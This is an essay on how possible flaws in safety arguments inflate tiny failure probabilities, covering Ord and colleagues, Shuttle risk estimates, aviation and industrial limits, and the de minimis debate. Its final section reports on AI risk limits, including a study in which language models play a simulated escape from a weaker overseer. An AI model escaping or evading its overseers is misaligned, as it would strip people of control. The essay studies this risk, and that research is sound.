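A bound on a failure probability is only as reliable as the argument behind it. The engineer may have chosen the wrong operational profile, overlooked a way for the system to fail, or made an arithmetic error. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) analyzes how the possibility of such mistakes affects estimates of very small probabilities. The paper focuses on catastrophes that could kill billions of people, but its reasoning applies to any very small probability estimate.

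Suppose a team of scientists calculates that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the claim that the team's argument is sound. The team has really calculated P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe if it has made no serious mistake. Anyone who has to decide what to do needs P(X), which is

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and that if it is, the catastrophe has a probability of one in a thousand. Then

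P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

a thousand times the calculated figure. The team's 10⁻⁹ hardly affects the answer. If the team had claimed that the catastrophe was impossible, so that P(X | A) was zero, P(X) would still be 10⁻⁶. But if the team had calculated 10 per cent, an extra one in a million would be too small to notice.

### How often are such arguments flawed?

Nobody has reliable statistics on mistakes in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues looked at retractions of scientific papers instead. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. One statistical model suggested that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal's papers got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Journals retract only papers with serious and noticeable flaws, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher.

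Studies suggest that hospital staff get drug doses wrong 1 to 2 per cent of the time, even though lives depend on them. Scientists probably make fewer mistakes, but Ord and colleagues doubt that their error rate is many orders of magnitude lower, and estimate about one mistake per thousand simple calculations. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11 per cent of the statistical results.

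An argument with correct arithmetic can also fail because its model or theory is wrong. The physicists who designed the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 understood the relevant theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity was supplying more heat. If the theory, the model and the arithmetic each have a 0.999 chance of being good enough, the whole argument has a 0.997 chance, and rechecking the arithmetic improves only one of the three.

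These figures show that mistakes are common, but not how often a mistake ruins a conclusion. Most of the errors in the two journals came from rounding or copying. Ord and colleagues also made a mistake when they described how NASA lost a spacecraft in 1999 because of a mix-up of units. They called it the Mars Climate Observer instead of the Mars Climate Orbiter, but this doesn't affect their argument.

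### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the planet into more of itself. A 1999 analysis put the probability below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation, based on evidence that cosmic rays, which are particles from space, have collided at high energies for billions of years without destroying the stars we can see. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake was 0.3 per cent, which is more than a million times the calculated risk.

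In 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. If such collisions did destroy planets, only people on surviving planets would be around to study the evidence, so the Earth's survival proves less than it seems to. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument and calculated a risk below 10⁻¹² per year, so this particular flaw had not hidden a danger.

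Ord and colleagues considered the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which was about to start. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster had to be below 1,000 divided by 6.5 billion, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15 per cent. They stressed that these numbers were only illustrative, but they thought nobody had justified a conditional probability that low, and they wanted more analysis. The collider has since run without destroying the Earth, although by Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning this is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

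### The same problem in software

Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent confident that a shutdown system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 10⁻³, and can't defend any more detailed belief. Using 10⁻³ as the pfd when assessing the rest of the plant would ignore the 1 per cent doubt about that bound.

The worst-case formula of Bishop and colleagues shows why she shouldn't. She claims a bound y of 0.001 with a doubt x of 0.01. At worst, the pfd is y if she is right and 1 if she is wrong, so

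P(failure) ≤ (1 − x) · y + x · 1 = x + y − xy.

With her figures, this is 0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00001, or about 0.011, which is eleven times the bound she was 99 per cent confident in. About nine tenths of it comes from her 1 per cent doubt. If she were 99 per cent confident in a bound of 10⁻⁶ instead, the result would still be just over 0.01.

This is the formula for catastrophes, with P(X | A) set to y and P(X | not A) set to 1. Setting P(X | not A) to 1 assumes that the system never works if she is wrong, which a few tests could rule out.

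Bishop and colleagues also warn against using such a figure as the pfd in the repetition formula. Over 100 demands, doing so would give a 67 per cent chance of at least one failure, whereas her beliefs imply a chance of at most about 10 per cent.

Regulators have usually paid more attention to the bound itself than to how confident they can be in the argument for it. A British study group discussed a rule that companies should be "As Confident As Reasonably Practicable" in their safety claims, to match the existing rule that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. Nobody had taken up the idea when Bishop and colleagues were writing.

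### One in 100 or one in 100,000?

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, reports in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

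People disagreed almost as much about the main engines alone:

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman made his own rough estimate from the record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so one surprise in that time works out to about 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

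Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed. Feynman thought that special care might get the failure rate for a mature design below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". They were describing how reliable a crewed vehicle ought to be, without showing that the Shuttle was that reliable.

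Officials also misread the warnings they had. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the Shuttle's booster rockets, and on an earlier flight hot gas had eroded one ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, even though it still stands, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all, just as the rings were not supposed to erode. Officials took each safe return with damaged seals as evidence that the next flight would be safe.

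Someone listening to both sides in 1985 didn't have to decide who was right. If she had thought the managers 90 per cent likely to be right and the engineers 10 per cent, her probability of losing the next Shuttle would have been

0.9 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 0.001.

Less than 1 per cent of this comes from the managers' figure, even though she mostly believed them.

The New York Times (2005) reported that NASA had lost two Shuttles in 113 flights by July 2005, or 1 in 57. NASA lost no more before retiring the fleet in 2011, after 135 flights. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. The engineers' estimate predicts 1.35 losses.

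Even the engineers may have been too optimistic about the early flights. A later NASA analysis, reported by collectSPACE, put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, which ended with *Challenger*. These hindsight estimates come from another model and may be too high. If they are right, the Shuttle had only about a 7 per cent chance of surviving the 24 flights before *Challenger*. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. After the two accidents revealed those causes, the risk fell in steps, by almost a factor of ten overall.

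### When the records leave something out

A cautious assessor can also start from a wrong assumption. The driverless-car monitor that Salako and Muhammad study can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger, but some logs record only that it failed, not how. Conservative Bayesian inference may not protect an assessor who lacks this detail.

A log that records failures without their type is enough if the monitor has never failed, because there are no failures to classify. After a single failure, the type can matter a great deal. Suppose that a good monitor fails once in ten billion decisions and a bad one once in a billion. If the log records only "failure", the odds that the monitor is good fall by a factor of ten. Now suppose the log shows that the failure was a false alarm. If a good monitor's failures are nearly all misses, with a false alarm only once in 10¹⁵ decisions, and a bad monitor's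 failures are all false alarms, the odds fall by a factor of a million. If a good monitor never raised false alarms, one false alarm would prove that this monitor was bad, and no later record could change that.

An assessor who has stated beliefs only about the total failure rate has not ruled out this last possibility, so her worst-case confidence drops to zero. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, her confidence can recover because she can justify a minimum rate of 10⁻¹⁵ for each kind of failure. But after a failure that follows about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, she needs around 10¹³ more for it to recover, about a thousand times as many as she would think she needed if the log didn't separate the two kinds.

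The thousandfold difference comes from a worst case with invented numbers, but the mistake it exposes is real. The method is conservative only for the evidence and statistical model that the assessor gives it, and she can make the result too optimistic by describing the evidence too coarsely. If she can't find out which kinds of failure occurred, Salako and Muhammad advise her to repeat the calculation for every possible combination and use the lowest confidence that results.

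More detailed logs help, but someone still has to label the failures. When the monitor makes a car brake, nobody sees what would have happened if the car had kept going. Analysts have to simulate that to decide whether the braking was a false alarm, and the simulation may be wrong. Salako and Muhammad leave that uncertainty out of their calculations.

### Who decides the risk if the argument fails?

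Nearly everything depends on P(X | not A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed. With a calculated risk of 10⁻⁹ and a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, the total is:

| Probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |

A flaw in an argument for safety does not show that the system is dangerous. Scott Alexander (2010), in the forum post *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, proposes falling back on whatever one would have believed without the argument. If a model puts a politician's chance of winning an election at 99.9999999 per cent and the model turns out to be broken, the fallback might be 50 per cent. But someone who doubts her understanding of a lottery with a billion players should still give any particular player a one in a billion chance of winning,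 because even if the lottery is rigged, she has no reason to think it is rigged in that player's favour.

On this view, an argument that is 99 per cent likely to be sound can reduce the probability of a disaster by at most a factor of 100, however small a probability it gives. Alexander's most extreme example is a creationist who calculated odds of 10 to the power of 4,478,296 against a living cell forming by chance. The arithmetic may have been right, but the calculation assumed that all the parts of a cell had to come together at once.

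For a collider, people disagree about what they would believe without the safety argument. A physicist can't fall back on the claim that the same collisions have happened in nature for billions of years, because that is the argument in doubt. Choosing a round number such as one in a thousand doesn't solve the problem either. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* points out that a number chosen out of ignorance puts no limit on the true value, and that any error in it carries through to the final answer. Ord and colleagues took a more useful approach to the Large Hadron Collider by working out how low the number had to be and then asking whether anyone could defend it.

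Software engineers can often do better, because they can run the program. Suppose an engineer has a proof that a program is perfect but thinks the proof has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If she knows nothing else, her worst-case probability of a failure on the next demand is 10⁻³. After 3,000 failure-free demands, conservative Bayesian inference reduces this to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷.

### Does the doubt ever end?

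Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument may be wrong. They suppose, very pessimistically, that there is a 90 per cent chance that people should take the calculated 10⁻⁹ at face value after all. The total is then

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷,

which is still a hundred times the calculated figure.

A sceptic could also doubt the one in a thousand risk of catastrophe given a flaw. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that this figure is baseless, and that catastrophe is then certain. The total risk rises only from 10⁻⁶ to about 2 × 10⁻⁶, and further doubt about the baseless case can't raise it, because that case already assumes certain catastrophe. Doubt about how often arguments fail matters more. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the argument belongs to a kind that fails one time in ten, the average chance of a flaw rises from 0.001 to about 0.011, and the total risk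 rises about elevenfold.

The forum discussion was mainly about which of these kinds an argument belongs to. In *Advancing Certainty*, a writer called komponisto argues that "we are not stuck with the inferential powers of our ancestors", so mistakes like Kelvin's need not limit our confidence today. In a later exchange, *I've got to admit I disagree with a lot of Advancing Certainty*, komponisto defends an earlier estimate of 0.001 for the probability that Amanda Knox was guilty. An Italian court had convicted Knox, an American student, of murder, and Italy's highest court later cleared her. Alexander doubts that anyone could judge a thousand such trials and be wrong only once.

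Another commenter replied that people only have to recognise the easy cases, not get the hard ones right. With a calculator, for example, someone could probably say which of the first thousand odd numbers are prime with at most one mistake. That is a good answer, but people are bad at judging how sure they should be from how sure they feel. According to *Probability and Predictions*, people who say they are 99 per cent sure of a trivia answer are wrong about 20 per cent of the time, and those who claim a one in a million chance of error are wrong about 5 per cent of the time.

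We should estimate the chance that an argument is flawed from the record of similar arguments, where there is one. Trivia questions are a poor guide to machine-checked proofs, since Fonseca and colleagues found mistakes in specifications but none in the proofs.

### When a second argument helps

If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The official safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider used this idea to address the fear that the machine might create a black hole. Physicists first argued that any such black hole would vanish almost at once. If that was wrong, they argued, it would probably keep its electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth without harming it. If that was wrong too, black holes able to consume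 the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which astronomers still observe.

Ord and colleagues praised this structure because each argument covers part of the risk left by the ones before it. But the arguments share some physics, and doubt about that physics limits how much confidence they can provide together, just as doubt about what a reactor's two shutdown systems share limits confidence in the pair.

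A proof and a set of tests can share a mistake too. If the test oracle relies on the same wrong specification as the proof, the 3,000 failure-free demands do not reduce the risk from that specification. The engineer needs an oracle from another source, such as a physical model of the reactor built by people who have not seen the specification.

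## When may a small risk be treated as zero?

Engineers can rarely promise that a risk is zero, because even a good safety argument may contain a mistake. To decide whether a system may run, they set a limit above zero and approve systems whose risk is below it.

### Where 10⁻⁹ comes from

Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour goes back to Concorde. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), American guidance for aircraft makers, British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused 10 per cent of these. They concluded that Concorde's systems together should cause less than one severe accident in ten million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.

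To check that total, they would have had to analyse every dangerous failure on the aircraft together. They assumed instead that an aircraft has at most a hundred *failure conditions*, such as the loss of all flight controls, that could cause a catastrophe. Each got an equal share:

(10⁻⁶ × 0.1) / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, calls the figure of a hundred failure conditions arbitrary. If an aircraft had a thousand, each just meeting the limit of 10⁻⁹, the total would be 10⁻⁶, equal to the overall accident rate the regulators started from. According to the trade magazine Vertical, European regulators planned to apply the same limit to electric air taxis over cities, although the figure of a hundred was a guess about large aircraft.

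Less serious failures may happen more often:

| Worst effect of the failure | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor: some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major: distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous: serious injury or death for a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic: several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The FAA calls a catastrophic failure "extremely improbable" if it is not expected to occur during the whole life of all aircraft of a type. Meeting the numerical limit doesn't guarantee this. In Littlewood and Strigini's example of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each failure condition at the limit has about a 10 per cent chance of occurring within thirty years. If a hundred conditions were at the limit, the fleet would have about ten catastrophes on average in that time.

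The FAA therefore doesn't rely on the calculated probability alone, which testing a new aircraft couldn't confirm. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is also not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The FAA stresses that its figures are not goals for the accident rate, and it may accept a calculated 3 × 10⁻⁹ as close enough.

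### Integrity levels and reasonable cost

The software company itemis and the instrument maker PR electronics list the same limits for the four integrity levels of IEC 61508, the industrial safety standard:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, for systems in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
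| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The columns are roughly equivalent for a system that faces one demand a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so a pfd of 10⁻⁴ then corresponds to about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour.

The level a system needs depends on how much it has to reduce a danger. Suppose a chemical plant overheats once every ten years and would kill someone each time without a shutdown system. If the company accepts one such death in 50,000 years, the shutdown system may fail on one demand in 5,000. That is a pfd of 2 × 10⁻⁴, or level 3. itemis says the numbers apply only to random hardware failures because it thinks nobody can meaningfully put a probability on software faults, a view Ladkin and Littlewood would dispute.

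A company that just meets a fixed limit has no reason to do more, even if an improvement would cost almost nothing. British safety law therefore requires companies to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the limits for British nuclear plants. A risk of death above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 10⁻⁶ is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep improving safety unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

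For example, suppose a barrier would reduce the yearly risk of a death from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁵ and last 25 years. On average, it would prevent 0.001 deaths. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the barrier is worth £2,000. The operator should probably still install it if it costs £5,000, since two and a half times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate, but could refuse if it costs £500,000.

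### The case for ignoring tiny risks

These limits all apply to risks that somebody has already considered. The *de minimis* principle goes further and allows people to leave a sufficiently small risk out of a decision. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, use the example of a medicine to show how accepting a risk differs from ignoring it. A patient may accept a high risk of side effects because the medicine is so useful, but that doesn't make the risk small enough to ignore.

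The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1714 that very improbable cases "must be neglected and assumed to be zero" (quoted in Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting*). He was trying to solve a puzzle about what is now called the St Petersburg game. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the player wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the expected winnings, because the prize doubles whenever the probability halves. The expected winnings are therefore infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay even $100 to play. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million counts only the first 19 tosses and values the game at $19.

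Monton (2019) revived Bernoulli's proposal in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that people should round very small probabilities down to zero, whatever is at stake. In *Pascal's mugging*, one of the cases Monton discusses, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a fantastic reward tomorrow. However little you believe the stranger, a large enough promised reward makes handing over the wallet look worthwhile on average. Monton argues that people who always follow expected value will, in such situations, very probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason.

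Treating small risks as zero has a drawback. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of such choices has at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless and recommend giving up a sure good for a tiny chance of an enormous one, as the person who gives up the wallet does. It may be timid and recommend refusing an enormous gain to avoid a minute extra risk. Or it may rank A above B and B above C, but not A above C.

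These arguments give a reactor's operator little reason to ignore small risks, because a reactor's risks involve neither infinite games nor unlimited promises. The practical case for ignoring some small risks is that nobody has time to investigate everything that might go wrong, and investigating a one-in-a-billion risk leaves less time for larger ones.

### Ten thousand ignored risks

Suppose a company ignores every risk below 10⁻⁴, and its plant has 10,000 independent faults that each have a probability of 10⁻⁵ of injuring someone this year. The chance of at least one injury is

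1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.095.

The company has ignored a risk of nearly one in ten. Whether its rule permits this depends on how it divides the risk up:

| What the company assesses | Probability of an injury | Below 10⁻⁴? |
|---|---|---|
| Each fault, per year | 0.00001 | Yes |
| Each group of 100 faults, per year | 0.001 | No |
| The whole plant, per year | 0.095 | No |
| The whole plant, per hour | 0.000011 | Yes |

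The plant is equally dangerous in every row.

Lundgren and Stefánsson turn this into a dilemma. In their example, a chemical gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of dying, and 10,000 towns of 1,000 people each decide whether to allow it. Each town faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of a death and may ignore it. But if every town does, about ten people will die. It seems absurd to ignore deaths that are practically certain, so the decision should apparently cover everyone. But then a regulator would also have to consider future generations and chemicals that don't exist yet, which nobody can do, and the principle would no longer save any effort.

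A smaller threshold doesn't solve the problem. The philosopher Martin Peterson wrote that no one seems to doubt that a lifetime risk of 10⁻¹² is negligible. But Lundgren and Stefánsson imagine a world of 10²⁰ people, where a fatal risk of that size would kill 100 million.

Another proposal is to ignore harms that nobody could later detect. Lundgren and Stefánsson answer it with an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who imagined substances that each raise the risk of death by 0.5 percentage points. Investigators can identify a substance's victims if the risk was practically zero before, but if it was already 10 per cent, they can't distinguish the extra deaths from random variation. The proposal would therefore count only the second kind of substance as harmless, although both are equally deadly.

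Aviation offers a partial solution to the dilemma. Its regulators set an acceptable total risk and divided it among failure conditions, instead of judging each one separately. A company could likewise ignore small risks only while their sum stays within a fixed budget. With a budget of 10⁻⁴, it could ignore ten risks of 10⁻⁵ but not 10,000 of them. It would need only upper limits on the number and size of the risks, not a detailed study of each. Lundgren and Stefánsson could fairly reply that the limit on the number may itself be a guess, as aviation's figure of one hundred failure conditions was.

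Other defenders have changed the threshold, so that a small risk may be ignored only when strong knowledge supports the estimate. Terje Aven and a co-author called the principle useful for handling risk in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren reply to this defence in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022). Requiring strong knowledge guards against careless estimates, but 10,000 independent, well-supported risks of 10⁻⁵ still give a 9.5 per cent chance that at least one occurs.

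Martin Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, replaces probability with abnormality as the test for which risks to ignore. Roughly, an event is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. A particular ticket winning a large lottery is very improbable but needs no such explanation, since some ticket has to win. If two events are each abnormal enough to ignore, then so is the event that one or the other happens, so dividing a risk differently no longer changes whether it can be ignored. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) raised three objections in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, and Smith answered them in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. The theory may make ignoring small risks consistent, but it doesn't make it safe, because 10,000 abnormal failures with a probability of 10⁻⁵ each are as likely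 to hurt someone as 10,000 equally probable normal ones.

Cibinel (2023) argues that the problem is general. In a lottery with a million equally likely prizes, each prize has a negligible probability, but it would be silly to ignore them all and call the ticket worthless. A rule for ignoring small probabilities must therefore specify which ones to keep. Cibinel concludes that any precise rule either still lets tiny chances of huge rewards dominate decisions or leads to circular preferences.

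Treating a small risk as zero also discards useful information. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that people who exclude improbable cases become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one. Lundgren and Stefánsson give the example of two playground paints that are identical except that one very slightly raises the risk of cancer for children with a rare condition. Someone who ignores that risk has to call the paints equally good, although the safer one is plainly better. This objection applies only to ignoring the risk completely, because a buyer who uses tiny risks to break ties would still choose the safer paint.

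### Paying extra for zero

People also make the opposite mistake, and value the step from a small risk to zero more than a larger reduction elsewhere. Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993), in *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*, looked for this *zero-risk bias* in a postal survey. They got replies from 433 American legislators, judges, company heads, environmentalists, economists and waste-policy experts. Landfills were causing eight cancer cases a year in a large city and four in a smaller one, and respondents ranked three plans:

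| Plan | Cases left in the large city | Cases left in the smaller city | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly clean both | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Completely clean the smaller city's landfill | 6 or 7 | 0 | 6 or 5 |
| Concentrate on the large city | 3 | 3 | 6 |

For half the respondents, all three plans prevented six cases, and 18 per cent ranked the complete cleanup first. This is weak evidence of a bias, because random ranking would have put it first a third of the time. For the other half, the complete cleanup prevented only five cases, so it should have come last, but 42 per cent didn't rank it last and 11 per cent ranked it first. Economists and waste experts did so least often.

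The second result suggests a real preference for zero, though some respondents may have been careless or may have been thinking about fairness between the cities. Only 9 per cent of the legislators and 45 per cent of the judges replied, and Baron and colleagues say that conclusions about bias from such a questionnaire are tentative.

Psychologists have found a similar pattern with gains, which they call the *certainty effect*. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 experiment, 80 per cent of people preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. When the experimenters divided both probabilities by four, which kept their ratio but removed the certainty, 65 per cent preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* reports a newer experiment with 409 people. Their average preference for the less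 likely gain was 3.94 when neither option was certain and 3.05 when the alternative was certain. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation, which is a modest effect.

Paying extra to eliminate a risk can still be reasonable if doing so brings benefits that reducing it to a low level doesn't. The US Environmental Protection Agency (2017) describes research in which homes near the worst hazardous waste sites, sometimes three miles away or more, lost more than $10,000 in value. If only a complete cleanup restores those prices, restoring them for 5,000 homes is worth at least $50 million, on top of the value of preventing any illness. Exaggerated fear may cause some of that loss, but the owners still lose the money.

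Removing a danger also means that nobody has to monitor it or keep estimating its size. A risk of 10⁻⁵ that seemed negligible for one plant becomes a problem if the company builds 10,000 of them, while a risk of zero stays at zero. But in Baron and colleagues' second version, a complete cleanup leaves one more person with cancer every year, so these benefits have to be real and large enough to outweigh that.

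### Limits for AI

Developers of the most capable AI models seldom set a limit on the probability of harm. Ziosi and colleagues found in April 2026 that these developers mostly use *capability thresholds*, which trigger extra safeguards when a model can, for example, help make a biological weapon. Such a threshold indicates that harm is possible but doesn't measure how likely it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's policy at zero per cent on whether it stated its risk tolerance in numbers. The policy referred only to capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks".

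European law doesn't supply the number either. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires measures that leave both the risk from each hazard and the overall risk at a level "judged to be acceptable". The requirement on overall risk stops a provider from approving a long list of small hazards one at a time, but the Act has no formula for adding them up. Under a separate EU code of practice for general-purpose models, developers should set criteria for acceptable risk and include a safety margin, but they may describe the risk in words such as "moderate". Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often leave out the margin and rarely explain how they combine different risks.

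Many developers judge a new model by how much risk it adds compared with a baseline, such as their previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise unnoticed. If 50 releases each add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster, and developers treat each increase as zero, they miss a total increase of 5 percentage points.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), including the physicist Max Tegmark, define the *Compton constant* as the probability that people lose control of a superintelligent AI. They named it after the physicist Arthur Compton, who is said to have supported the first nuclear test after putting the chance that it would ignite the atmosphere below 3 × 10⁻⁵. PC Gamer quotes Tegmark as telling companies, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". He hopes, according to the Ukrainian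 news site dev.ua, that if several companies agreed on a figure, governments would find the political will for global safety rules.

Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if the danger recurs. If each new attempt at control carries the same risk p, equal to the constant, the repetition formula applies, so the number of attempts matters as much as the size of p. The chance of staying in control drops to one half after about seven attempts at p = 0.1, and after about 23,000 at p = 3 × 10⁻⁵.

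But nobody knows p. According to Engels and colleagues, Yann LeCun considers it negligible, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts it at 10 to 20 per cent. Alan Turing and Geoffrey Hinton thought it high enough to make losing control the default outcome. The Guardian reported in *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) that Tegmark had calculated a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. In an older essay, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates estimated the probability of a catastrophe from an out-of-control AI at about 1.6 per cent, and stressed that the inputs were uncertain by orders of magnitude.

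Engels and colleagues had language models play games in which a weaker AI tries to oversee a stronger one. For a large gap in ability, they estimated that oversight would succeed 9.4 per cent of the time in a simulated escape and 51.7 per cent of the time in a debate, where a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The models were only acting out an escape, and Engels and colleagues say that more realistic games are needed before such results can serve as estimates of p.

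Ziosi and colleagues describe wider objections to numerical limits. A rate for losing control of a superintelligence can't be calculated from past cases, because there are none. Some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to express as a probability. A precise figure may also hide the uncertainty behind it and give false reassurance, as AECL's 10⁻¹¹ did.

A limit can be useful even when the estimates are this poor. The mathematician Häggström (2025) compares the head of an AI company deciding on a release to a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge. The jump would save five minutes and has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Passengers can refuse without knowing whether the true figure is 1 or 3 per cent. If society set a limit of 10⁻⁴ for losing control of an AI, estimates of 1.6, 20 and 90 per cent would all be more than a hundred times above the limit. A developer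 who thinks the risk is negligible would have to show why, and could not pass just because the experts disagree.
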